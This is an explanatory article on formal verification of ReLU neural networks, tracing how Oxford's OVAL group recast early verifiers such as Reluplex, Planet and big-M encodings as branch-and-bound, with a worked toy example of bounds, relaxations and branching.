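# Oxford's OVAL group and branch-and-bound verification of neural networks

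## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and who were the Oxford group?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated region. The weights are fixed after training, so the network is an ordinary mathematical function, and the requirement is a claim about that function that is either true or false. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the claim or find a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which the network fails the requirement.

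OVAL (Optimization for Vision and Learning), a research group in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, began working on neural network verification in 2017. Its members took the leading exact verifiers of the time, which their developers had presented as logic solvers, and recast them as cases of branch-and-bound, an optimisation method from 1960 that splits a hard minimisation problem into smaller ones and discards those that cannot affect the answer. The group then spent several years replacing the parts of that method with better ones.

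### Proof against testing

The problem has three ingredients in the formulation that Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, adopted: a network that computes a function $f$, a bounded set $\mathcal{C}$ of inputs, and a property $P$ of the outputs. The task is to prove

$$x \in \mathcal{C} \;\Rightarrow\; P(f(x)).$$

Their example is the robustness of an image classifier. Such a network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Take an image $a$ that the network classifies correctly, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all images in which every pixel is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the same pixel in $a$. The property is that the correct label scores higher than every other label. If it holds throughout $\mathcal{C}$, no adversarial example (an image altered slightly so that the network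 misclassifies it) exists within that distance of $a$.

Engineers usually test a classifier on images that they held back from training. Bunel and his co-authors object, quoting Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". There are too many possible images to test them all. A small grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If each pixel could take only two values, $\epsilon$ above the original and $\epsilon$ below it, there would already be $2^{784}$ pictures to try, or about $10^{236}$, and these are only the corners of the region. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) note in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, that the input space as a whole is in effect infinite, so nobody can check it point by point.

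Testing a network on a finer grid of points still does not prove it correct. Katz, Barrett and colleagues made this objection in *Reluplex* (2017) to an earlier method that replaced the neighbourhood of an image with a finite set of points. That method's guarantee holds only if the points represent the whole neighbourhood faithfully, and a failure could lie between them.

Robustness is one of many properties that can be verified. Katz and colleagues worked on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and proved, among other things, that one network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. This property describes how the controller should behave over a whole range of situations, whereas a robustness proof for an image classifier covers only inputs close to one picture and does not carry over to the next. Katz and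 colleagues also tried to verify a global version of robustness, in which any two inputs that lie close together must produce similar outputs. This requires two copies of the network side by side and an unrestricted input region, and they managed it only for small networks.

### ReLU networks and why the problem is hard

Each layer of these networks first takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds constants, which is a linear (strictly, affine) step. It then applies an activation function to each sum. In a ReLU network that function is $\max(x, 0)$, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU is called active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative.

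All the difficulty comes from the kink in the ReLU. If every ReLU in the network is fixed as active or inactive, each active one is the identity and each inactive one is the constant zero, so the network becomes a single linear function. Fixing a ReLU as active requires its input to be at least zero, and fixing it as inactive requires its input to be at most zero. Together, these requirements are linear inequalities that define a polyhedron in the input space. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it divides its input region into polyhedra and is linear on each. Finding its smallest output on one of these polyhedra is a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear inequalities), which computers can solve in polynomial time.

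A toy network that Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use as their running example is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between $-2$ and $2$, two ReLUs and one output:

$$a = \max(x_1 + x_2,\, 0), \qquad b = \max(-x_1 - x_2,\, 0), \qquad y = -a - b.$$

The property to prove is $y > -5$. Two ReLUs give four combinations of active and inactive states. With $a$ active and $b$ inactive, $x_1 + x_2$ is at least zero and $y = -(x_1 + x_2)$, which is smallest at the corner $(2, 2)$, where it equals $-4$. With $a$ inactive and $b$ active, the smallest value is also $-4$ by symmetry, at $(-2, -2)$. If both are active or both inactive, $x_1 + x_2$ has to be zero and so does $y$. The true minimum is $-4$, so the property holds.

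Four linear programs are easy to solve, but the number doubles with every ReLU. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues report that general-purpose solvers, which treat the two states of each ReLU as separate logical cases, run into this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

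Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the explosion altogether? Probably not in general, because Katz and colleagues gave a proof that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest in it: a fast algorithm for any of them would be a fast algorithm for all, and nobody has found one. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula at once, where each clause has the form "$p$ or $q$ or $r$". From such a formula they build a network with one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not $x$" becomes $1 - x$. A clause becomes

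$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)),$$

which equals 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clauses, so its output reaches the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies them all. Anyone who could decide quickly whether the output can reach that number could solve 3-SAT quickly.

The proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) described and closed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must keep them near 0 or 1. The original proof did this by requiring that $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. At $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$ both terms are zero, so the constraint also allows one half. That value then satisfies both the clause "$x$ or $x$ or $x$" and the clause "not $x$ or not $x$ or not $x$", which no truth value can do. A later version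 of the Katz paper fixed this, and Sälzer and Lange give their own fix.

The other gap was in the proof of membership in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running it through the network, but they didn't limit how many digits the guess might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU and solve the rest as a linear program, for which known results limit the number of digits needed.

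Nobody had doubted the theorem itself. Their paper is more useful for showing that the problem is hard even for very simple networks, including those with one hidden layer and one output, and those whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). Their argument also shows that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Katz and colleagues could verify networks of 300 ReLUs because they found that many ReLUs hardly mattered during their searches.

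Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A counterexample, once found, is easy to check by running the network on it. But a proof that none exists has to account in some way for every combination of ReLU states, and no short certificate is known that would work in general.

The restriction to piecewise-linear networks still allows convolutions, batch normalisation once training has ended, and max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values. It excludes sigmoid and tanh activations. Bunel and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that the class covered most networks in practical use. That claim is now dated, since the transformers behind present-day language models contain attention layers that are not piecewise linear.

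### One output and its sign

Properties vary widely, and each early verifier accepted them in its own format. The Oxford group first rewrote every problem in one canonical form, as a network with a single output that must be positive everywhere in the region.

For a single linear inequality on the outputs, $c^{T} f(x) > b$, the rewriting adds one layer with weights $c$ and constant $-b$, so the new output is $c^{T} f(x) - b$. The property holds if the minimum of this output over $\mathcal{C}$ is positive. Otherwise, the input that attains the minimum is a counterexample. In the toy network, the canonical output is $y + 5$. Its minimum is 1, so the property holds by a margin of 1.

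Compound properties need max units. At least one of these inequalities holds when the largest of the differences $c_i^{T} f(x) - b_i$ is positive, and all of them hold when the smallest is positive. The smallest difference is minus the largest of the negated differences, so a max unit can compute it with two changes of sign. Robustness requires all the inequalities to hold, so the final output is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The max units can be converted to ReLUs through the identity $\max(p, q) = \max(p - q, 0) + q$. Since $q$ must also pass through the same layer of ReLUs, Bunel and colleagues write it as $\max(q - l, 0) + l$, where $l$ is any lower bound on $q$.

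Written out, the search for a counterexample is a search for values that satisfy

$$l_0 \le x_0 \le u_0, \qquad \hat{x}_{i+1} = W_{i+1} x_i + b_{i+1}, \qquad x_i = \max(\hat{x}_i, 0), \qquad \hat{x}_n \le 0.$$

Here $x_0$ is the input and $l_0$ and $u_0$ are the limits of the region. The hat marks a value before its ReLU, and $\hat{x}_n$ is the single output. Without the third condition, the problem would be a linear program.

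The rewriting lets one procedure handle a property with several "or" clauses, which Katz and colleagues had to break into separate queries. More importantly, it turns the logical question of whether the constraints can all hold together into a problem in optimisation, the group's area of expertise, where the task is to find the minimum and check its sign. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting does not make any problem easier.

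### Bounds, relaxations and complete verifiers

A verifier can determine the sign of the minimum without computing its exact value. A lower bound is a number the minimum cannot fall below, so a positive lower bound proves the property. The output at any single input is an upper bound on the minimum, so an input whose output is zero or negative refutes the property. If neither bound settles the sign, the verifier has to keep working.

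Lower bounds come from relaxations, which replace the problem's constraints with looser ones that are easier to handle. The looser constraints allow everything the real network can do and some things it cannot, so the relaxed minimum is never above the true minimum.

The cheapest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which pushes ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes $\hat{x} = \sum_k w_k x_k + b$, and each $x_k$ lies between $l_k$ and $u_k$. The smallest conceivable value of $\hat{x}$ pairs positive weights with lower limits and negative weights with upper ones:

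$$\hat{l} = \sum_{w_k > 0} w_k l_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} w_k u_k + b.$$

The largest value follows by swapping the limits, and a ReLU then cuts both ends off at zero.

In the toy network, $x_1 + x_2$ lies between $-4$ and $4$, and so does $-x_1 - x_2$. Hence $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 4, and $y = -a - b$ is at least $-8$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, which requires $y$ to be greater than $-5$. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, although both depend on $x_1 + x_2$. It therefore includes the case where both equal 4, which would require $x_1 + x_2$ to be $4$ and $-4$ at once.

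The ranges $[-4, 4]$ on the inputs of the two ReLUs are examples of intermediate bounds, which almost every verifier needs before it can compute tighter bounds on the output. A ReLU whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero is always active or always inactive, so it is linear over the whole region. A ReLU whose range has zero in its interior is unstable (the group's papers also write "unfixed" or "ambiguous"), and only unstable ReLUs need a relaxation. Both ReLUs of the toy network are unstable on the full region. On the smaller square where $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from 1 to 2, the first is always active and the second always inactive, and interval arithmetic gives the exact lower bound, $y \ge -4$. The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the region as well as the network, which is why a larger $\epsilon$ can make the same classifier much harder to verify.

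Interval arithmetic on its own is an incomplete verifier, which means it proves some true properties and returns no answer on the rest. A complete verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. If it reaches its time limit first, it also returns no answer.

Bunel and colleagues add a third class, "unsound" methods, which can only show that some false properties are false. The usual example is a program that searches for adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues call a method "sound" if its verdict that a property holds is always right, and by this definition both complete and incomplete verifiers are sound. All of these claims assume exact arithmetic, but the programs compute with rounded floating-point numbers. Katz and colleagues left firmer guarantees about rounding to future work, and Liu and colleagues put the matter outside the scope of their survey.

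### The people and the papers

OVAL is in the Information Engineering part of the department. According to the University of Oxford's *Optimization for Vision and Learning (OVAL)* page, the group works on optimisation algorithms for computer vision and machine learning, including "global optimization for neural network verification". M. Pawan Kumar and Philip Torr were the two senior researchers behind the verification work. Torr leads a larger computer vision group, which he brought to Oxford in 2013, eight years after it was founded, according to the University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning* page. That group's own site, Torr Vision, lists Kumar, Pushmeet Kohli and Rudy Bunel among its former doctoral students. The 2017 paper's five authors were Torr, these three former students and Ilker Turkaslan, also at Oxford.

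Their earlier work helps to explain their approach to verification. The dblp bibliography's page for Rudy Bunel lists papers from 2016 and 2017 that he wrote with Kumar, Torr, Kohli and others on dense conditional random fields, which are models that label all the pixels of an image jointly. In those papers they relax a hard discrete problem into a continuous one, in one case a linear program, and look for fast ways to solve it. Researchers with that training could be expected to treat verification as a minimisation problem that needs good bounds.

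Kohli had moved to DeepMind by 2017, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, also of DeepMind, co-authored the later bounding methods. The 2020 journal article acknowledges grants from the European Research Council and Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), including one under the joint EPSRC/MURI scheme. It also acknowledges the Royal Academy of Engineering and FiveAI, a British self-driving start-up with an Oxford office. Bosch later acquired FiveAI, according to the home page of Puneet Dokania, who works there. A company that wants neural networks to drive cars has an obvious interest in proofs about them, though the acknowledgement does not describe FiveAI's contribution.

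The main verification papers appeared in this order:

- **2017:** a preprint under the title *Piecewise Linear Neural Network verification: A comparative study*, which became *A Unified View* at the NeurIPS conference in 2018.
- **2019:** Bunel's doctoral thesis, *Formal verification of neural networks*.
- **2020:** the long journal version, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, with Jingyue Lu of the Department of Statistics as joint first author; a paper by Lu and Kumar on a learned rule for splitting; and *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, on faster bounds.
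- **2021:** *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, on tighter bounds, and *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, which assembled a complete verifier for graphics processors.
- **2022:** *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, on training networks so that they are easier to verify.
- **2024:** *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, also on training.

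Alessandro De Palma is the first author of both 2021 papers and both training papers. His thesis, *Efficient neural network verification and training* (2023), gathers much of this work. Kumar and Torr supervised it, and an EPSRC doctoral centre for autonomous machines funded it. The group's GitHub account, oval-group, has 18 public repositories, including the code for the first paper and for the later bounding methods.

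The university's page still describes OVAL as a group that works on verification, but several of the main authors have moved on. De Palma is an assistant professor in data science at the London School of Economics, according to LSE's *Dr Alessandro De Palma* page. Kohli leads Google DeepMind's science unit, according to Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli* page. Torr still heads his vision group at Oxford, and ELLIS Oxford's undated *M. Pawan Kumar* page lists Kumar as an associate professor there.

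## In what sense are the early verifiers all branch-and-bound?

Once verification is posed as a question about the sign of a minimum, it needs a method that can establish that no lower point exists. Branch-and-bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig devised for problems with integer variables, can do this, whereas gradient descent can settle at a low point without determining whether there is a lower one elsewhere. Two of the verifiers that Bunel and colleagues recast as branch-and-bound, Reluplex and Planet, came out of research on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which builds programs that decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true.

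### The generic algorithm

The algorithm works on a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It also keeps two numbers. $U$ is the lowest output found so far at any actual input, and $L$ is a value that the minimum cannot fall below. $U$ starts at plus infinity and $L$ at minus infinity. One round goes like this:

1. Take one subproblem off the list.
2. Split it into two or more smaller subproblems that together cover it.
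3. For each of these, compute an upper bound and a lower bound on the network's minimum output there.
4. If the upper bound is below $U$, lower $U$ to that value and delete from the list every subproblem whose lower bound exceeds it.
5. If the new subproblem's own lower bound is below $U$, put it on the list. Otherwise discard it.
6. After the last piece, set $L$ to the smallest lower bound on the list.

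The rounds continue until $U$ and $L$ differ by less than a small tolerance, and the algorithm then returns $U$. Discarding subproblems this way is safe because the network already attains the output $U$ at some input, and a discarded subproblem contains no lower output.

A verifier only needs the sign of the minimum, so Bunel and colleagues simplify the procedure by starting the upper bound $U$ at 0. The search can then immediately discard any subproblem with a positive lower bound, and it stops if it finds an input with a negative output. If no subproblems remain, the property holds.

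The verifier can also do without the lower bound by adding the requirement $\hat{x}_n \le 0$ to the relaxation and checking whether any solution remains. If none does, it can discard the subproblem. This version makes the connection to SMT possible, since SMT solvers only check whether a set of constraints can all be satisfied at once and do not minimise anything.

The outline leaves open the search strategy that picks the next subproblem, the branching rule that splits it, and the methods that compute the upper and lower bounds. The group's own implementation always picks the subproblem with the smallest lower bound. It computes lower bounds by solving a linear programming relaxation, and upper bounds by running the network on random inputs or on the input that minimizes the relaxation.

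When the property is true, $U$ stays at 0 throughout, so the verifier must eventually split every subproblem with a negative lower bound. The order in which it picks subproblems therefore doesn't affect which ones it splits, as long as each split depends only on the subproblem itself. If the property is false, a good order can reach a counterexample early.

The branching rule affects whether the search must end. A network with $k$ unstable ReLUs has at most $2^k$ combinations of states, and the relaxation is exact once every ReLU is fixed, so splitting on ReLUs always finishes. Splitting the input region into smaller boxes has no such limit, but the bounds converge to the true minimum as the boxes shrink, so the search can fail to finish only if that minimum is exactly zero.

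The early complete verifiers are all versions of branch-and-bound with particular choices filled in. They include ReluVal and Neurify, which Wang and colleagues published in 2018, and the big-M encoding, which passes the whole problem to a commercial integer-programming solver.

| Verifier | What it splits | How it chooses the split | Source of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | a ReLU | picks one that it has had to repair too often | linear constraints with a flat upper limit on each unstable ReLU |
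| Planet | a ReLU | no heuristic | linear program with a sloping upper limit |
| Big-M encoding | a ReLU, through a binary variable | the solver's own rules | linear program with fractional binary variables |
| ReluVal | an input range | gradient of the output | symbolic intervals |
| Neurify | a ReLU | gradient score | linear program |

As far as Bunel and colleagues could tell, none of the four dedicated tools ranks its subproblems. Each simply works through them.

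### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable and adjusts any value that falls outside its permitted range. An adjustment may push another value out of range, so the method repeats until every value is in range or no adjustment can help. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, its input $\hat{x}$ and its output $x$, and temporarily allows them to violate $x = \max(\hat{x}, 0)$. Once the linear constraints hold, it looks for a ReLU that violates this equation, changes one of the two values, and repairs any linear constraints that the change has broken.

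The 2020 paper traces Reluplex's first steps on the toy network. The network's two ReLUs have inputs $x_1+x_2$ and $-x_1-x_2$ and outputs $a$ and $b$, and the network's output is $y = -a-b$. All values start at 0. A counterexample needs $y \le -5$, so simplex sets $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $y = -5$. Both ReLU outputs are then wrong, because their inputs are still 0. Reluplex repairs the second ReLU by raising its input to 4. That input must equal $-x_1-x_2$, so the next linear repair moves $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $-2$, which makes the first ReLU's input $-4$. Its output $a$ should be 0, but it is still 1.

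The published trace stops there. Setting $a$ to 0 would raise $y$ to $-4$ and violate $y \le -5$ again. The repairs can never succeed, because the property is true and so has no counterexample.

To avoid repeating the same repairs indefinitely, Reluplex counts how many times it repairs each ReLU. After five repairs, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, it splits that ReLU into its active and inactive cases. The two cases overlap harmlessly at the boundary $\hat{x} = 0$.

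In branch-and-bound terms, this split is the branching rule, and the repairs are a search for an upper bound below zero. The repairs sometimes succeed without any splitting. Katz and colleagues give the example of a small network whose output always equals its input. A few repairs are enough to find an input between 0 and 1 with an output of at least 0.5.

The pruning step happens when simplex reports that the linear constraints have no solution. For a ReLU whose input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, Bunel and colleagues write the constraints that remain as

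$$x \ge \hat{x}, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad x \le u.$$

In the toy network, both upper limits are 4, so the relaxed minimum of $y$ is $-8$, no better than interval arithmetic. The relaxation still has solutions with $y \le -5$, so the verifier must split.

Suppose the verifier splits on $a$. In the inactive half, $a = 0$, so $y = -b \ge -4$, and the verifier can discard that half. In the active half, $a = x_1 + x_2$, which can be as large as 4. If the verifier keeps the old limit $b \le 4$, the split leaves the lower bound on $y$ at $-8$ in that half.

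But the active half also has the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. The input of $b$ is $-(x_1 + x_2)$, so it cannot be positive. This ReLU is therefore inactive, so $b = 0$ and the bound rises to $-4$. The bounds on both halves are now above $-5$, which proves the property with a single split.

Interval arithmetic would have missed this because it uses the ranges of $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately. The constraint cuts the square along its diagonal, so both ranges still run from $-2$ to $2$ in the active half. To find the new limit, the verifier has to solve a small linear program or reason with the equations directly. Reluplex reasons with the equations as it runs. Eliminating $x_1$ leaves an equation that sets one ReLU's input to minus the other's, so a limit on one gives a limit on the other. Katz and colleagues found this tightening extremely useful, and splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often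 enough to fix the rest.

### Planet's triangle

Ehlers's tool Planet, described in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), does the same kind of search but uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Each value represents the state of one ReLU. The solver fixes the states one after another, and a linear program checks whether the partial assignment still allows a counterexample. According to Bunel and colleagues, Planet does not try to guess a counterexample early. It reports one only after it has assigned a state to every ReLU.

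Planet's relaxation keeps $x \ge \hat{x}$ and $x \ge 0$ but replaces the flat limit $x \le u$ with a sloping one:

$$x \le u\,\frac{\hat{x} - l}{u - l}.$$

Because $\hat{x}$ is at most $u$, the fraction is at most 1, so the new limit is never above the old one and is usually well below it. On a graph of $x$ against $\hat{x}$, the three constraints form a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. With $l = -4$ and $u = 4$, as in the toy network, the triangle has an area of 8, while Reluplex's constraints allow an area of 24 over the same range. The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU, the smallest convex shape that contains its graph between $l$ and $u$. So no linear relaxation that constrains each ReLU separately, using only $l$ and $u$, can be tighter.

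On the toy network the slope makes splitting unnecessary. The two limits are

$$a \le \frac{(x_1 + x_2) + 4}{2}, \qquad b \le \frac{-(x_1 + x_2) + 4}{2}.$$

Adding them cancels the inputs and gives $a + b \le 4$, so $y \ge -4$, which is the true minimum. The bound is exact because this network reaches its minimum where the relaxation's sloping line touches the ReLU, at the ends of the ReLU's input range. In most networks the triangle relaxation leaves a gap between the bound and the true minimum, so the verifier has to split.

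Bunel and colleagues work through the same example in the 2020 paper but get a different number. They write that Planet refines the lower and upper bounds on $y$ to $-3$ and 5. The lower bound cannot be right, since the input $(2, 2)$ gives $y = -4$. The upper bound is valid but not useful, because $y$ is never positive. Interval arithmetic gives these same bounds for the canonical output $y + 5$, so they may have been taken from there by mistake. The paper's conclusion still holds, since the correct lower bound of $-4$ also proves the property before the SAT solver starts.

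For deeper networks, Planet's relaxation needs values of $l$ and $u$ for every hidden ReLU. A verifier can compute these from the relaxation itself, one layer at a time. With the constraints for the first layers in place, it solves two linear programs for each unit of the next layer to find the unit's smallest and largest inputs, then uses the results to draw that layer's triangles.

### The same triangle from integer programming

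A third route avoids writing a search procedure at all. Each ReLU gets a binary variable $\delta$ that records its state, and a general solver for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, does the rest. The group used an encoding by Tjeng and Tedrake:

$$x \ge 0, \quad x \ge \hat{x}, \quad x \le u\,\delta, \quad x \le \hat{x} - l\,(1 - \delta), \quad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

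If $\delta = 0$, the third constraint forces $x$ to be 0, and the second then requires $\hat{x} \le 0$. If $\delta = 1$, the fourth gives $x \le \hat{x}$, so $x = \hat{x}$, and the first requires $\hat{x} \ge 0$. These are the two cases of a ReLU split. In each case one constraint becomes too loose to have any effect. Big-M encodings are named after the large constant, traditionally written $M$, that is usually used to loosen constraints in this way.

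Solvers for such programs are themselves branch-and-bound algorithms. They first let every $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, solve the resulting linear program for a bound, and then fix one $\delta$ at a time. That first linear program turns out to be Planet's relaxation, as Bunel and colleagues show in an appendix. With a fractional $\delta$, the output $x$ must stay below both $u\,\delta$, which rises as $\delta$ grows, and $\hat{x} - l(1-\delta)$, which falls because $l$ is negative. The loosest choice is where the two are equal:

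$$\delta = \frac{\hat{x} - l}{u - l}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad x \le u\,\frac{\hat{x} - l}{u - l}.$$

This is the sloping side of the triangle, so Planet and the integer-programming approach start from the same lower bound if they use the same $l$ and $u$, although Planet came from logic and integer programming from operations research.

The limit on the output depends on the constants in the encoding. Another version, which the group attributes to Lomuscio and Maganti and to Cheng and colleagues, uses the single number $M = \max(-l, u)$ in both places. The same calculation then gives $x \le (\hat{x} + M)/2$. For a ReLU whose input runs from $-1$ to 3, this allows an output as high as 1 when the input is $-1$, where Planet's limit correctly gives 0. The two versions agree in the toy network because $-l = u$ there.

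Bunel and colleagues also found a practical problem with posing verification as a yes-or-no question. When the solver only had to find a point with an output of at most zero, it sometimes stopped at one with an output of exactly zero that was not a real counterexample. They attribute this to the large constants in the encoding. They prefer to minimise the output and interrupt the solver at the first negative value.

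### ReluVal, Neurify and splitting the input

ReluVal splits the input region instead of the ReLUs. To choose which input's range to split, it estimates each input's influence from the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs. It computes lower bounds by symbolic interval propagation, which carries linear formulas in the inputs from layer to layer instead of numbers. In the toy network, the formulas $x_1 + x_2$ and $-x_1 - x_2$ add up to zero, a connection that interval arithmetic loses.

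When we split the input, every piece is again a box, so even the crudest bounds improve. Suppose we cut the toy network's square at $x_1 = 0$. On the right half, $x_1 + x_2$ lies between $-2$ and 4, so $a \le 4$, $b \le 2$, and interval arithmetic gives $y \ge -6$. By symmetry, the left half has the same bound. We then cut each half at $x_2 = 0$. On the quarter where both inputs are positive, $a \le 4$ and $b = 0$. On the quarter where $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is negative, $a$ and $b$ are both at most 2. The bound is $-4$ on all four quarters, which proves the property with three splits and no linear program. This network has only two inputs to split, but an image has hundreds and can require many more splits.

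Its successor, Neurify, keeps the gradient-based scores but applies them to ReLUs, and gets its bounds from a linear-programming solver. Bunel and colleagues also include a procedure by Royo and colleagues in this family. It splits the input range to which the bounds of the unstable ReLUs are most sensitive.

### Learning from conflicts

When a subproblem contains no counterexample, Reluplex and Planet also work out which earlier splits were responsible. The generic algorithm has no step for this, and Bunel and colleagues mention it in a single sentence, as a source of "further pruning".

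One form of conflict analysis fits the branch-and-bound framework. Katz and colleagues describe a search that makes eight nested splits and then discovers a contradiction that was already present after the fifth. Reluplex can then undo the eighth, seventh and sixth splits at once. In branch-and-bound terms, it has belatedly found a better bound for a subproblem higher up the tree. The bound is still valid, so Reluplex can prune everything beneath that subproblem.

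Clause learning is harder to fit into branch-and-bound. A clause here states that certain ReLU states cannot occur together in any counterexample. Suppose the toy network had three more ReLUs that fed into nothing, and a verifier using Reluplex's constraints split on those first, creating eight subproblems. In the first, it would try making $a$ inactive and find that $y \ge -4$, which contradicts $y \le -5$. This argument uses only $a = 0$ and $b \le 4$, and the limit on $b$ holds over the whole region, so the same argument works in all eight subproblems. A solver that learns clauses would record "$a$ is active" and never try the inactive state again, whereas the plain algorithm would refute the same case eight times. The plain algorithm passes information from a subproblem to its own pieces, but shares nothing with other subproblems except the number $U$. With clause learning, the order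 of the search can matter for true properties too, because a useful clause saves more work the earlier it is learned.

Clauses are useful only if they are short. A clause that lists every split made so far rules out only the current subproblem, while one that involves just two ReLUs rules out a quarter of all combinations. Ehlers shortened Planet's clauses with elastic filtering, a linear programming technique for finding a small set of constraints that contradict one another.

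A more recent approach, described by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) in *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification*, derives the clause from a proof. Whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an evident contradiction. The weights form a proof, and the ReLUs whose fixed states the proof relies on form the clause. Isac and colleagues report a speed-up of two to three times over a similar verifier, and better results than the most optimised tools on queries that involve patterns of neuron activation. The gain is modest, perhaps partly because a good branching rule already avoids pointless splits like the three in the example, which leaves fewer repeated contradictions to learn from.

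### A relabelling or an explanation?

Researchers in satisfiability (SAT) solving arguably had a unified view already. Their standard architecture, DPLL(T), pairs a SAT solver that decides the cases with a separate theory solver that checks the arithmetic. Each decision splits a query in two, so the result is a search tree, as in branch-and-bound. From this perspective, OVAL's algorithm looks like DPLL(T) without clause learning. Isac and colleagues describe verification in these terms and complain that most modern verifiers either mix the two layers or separate them so completely that little information flows between them. They argue that a clean division would let verifiers benefit from decades of progress in SAT solving.

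The translation works in both directions, which suggests that the shared tree explains little. Almost any method that divides a problem into cases and rules them out one by one would qualify as branch-and-bound. In their survey, Liu and colleagues classified the verifiers differently. They described ReluVal and Neurify as combining search with reachability analysis (computing the set of outputs that a network can produce), and Reluplex and Planet as combining search with optimisation. They put a leading big-M verifier under optimisation alone, and listed the Oxford group's own method beside Planet as one more entry, not as a framework for the others.

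Bunel and colleagues defend the framework by its usefulness. The earlier tools came from optimisation, formal verification and machine learning, and describing them in the same way made it easier to see which part of one could replace a part of another. Their best evidence is a variant called reluBaB. Like Planet, it splits on ReLUs and uses the triangle relaxation, but it recomputes all the intermediate bounds for every subproblem, whereas Planet builds its approximation once. In the toy network, recomputing the bounds turned $-8$ into $-4$. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, reluBaB clearly outperformed Planet.

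The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Planet is written in C++ and uses a free linear-programming solver, while the group's code is in Python and uses a commercial one. Planet also learns clauses, which reluBaB does not. Still, Planet's slower solver can hardly explain the result, because Planet processed each subproblem about a thousand times faster on a sample of 20 properties. It did worse because it had far more subproblems to process, as the framework would predict for a verifier with weaker bounds.

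The optimisation view also gives the verifier a lower bound on each subproblem, which shows how far the subproblem is from being settled, whereas a feasibility check returns only a yes or no. The verifier can use the bound to choose which subproblem to examine next, or to compare possible splits by how much each would raise it, as the group's later rules BaBSB and BaBSR do. It also makes input splitting easier to include, because Planet's SAT solver assigns states to ReLUs and an input range has no such states. Branch-and-bound can handle networks that are not piecewise linear, provided that the verifier can compute valid bounds for them.

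The claim that the early verifiers are branch-and-bound therefore holds for their search trees and relaxations. It was productive because it treated the relaxation as a replaceable part. It also focused attention on bounds and branching. All the improvements that Bunel and colleagues propose in both versions of the paper concern these two components, and none concerns learning from conflicts. Their own verifiers followed the generic algorithm and did not learn from conflicts. Later tools such as NeuralSAT brought clause learning back.

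## How does a verifier decide what to split?

Branch-and-bound finishes quickly when each split raises the lower bounds of both subproblems, because the verifier can then discard them after little further work. A poor split leaves two subproblems that are each about as hard as the original, so the verifier has to do the same work twice. If the split is near the top of the search tree, this doubles almost all the work below it. The branching rule also has to find good splits quickly, since a hard problem can need many thousands of them.

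### Inputs or ReLUs

An input split leaves two smaller boxes, so the verifier can recompute all the intermediate bounds with the same method as before. A ReLU split removes all the relaxation error of the ReLU it fixes and can tighten the bounds in later layers, but it doesn't tighten those in earlier layers unless the verifier also works backwards from the new constraint on that ReLU's input. That constraint may contradict earlier ones, leaving a piece that contains no inputs. Input splitting never creates such empty pieces, which Bunel and colleagues count as an advantage.

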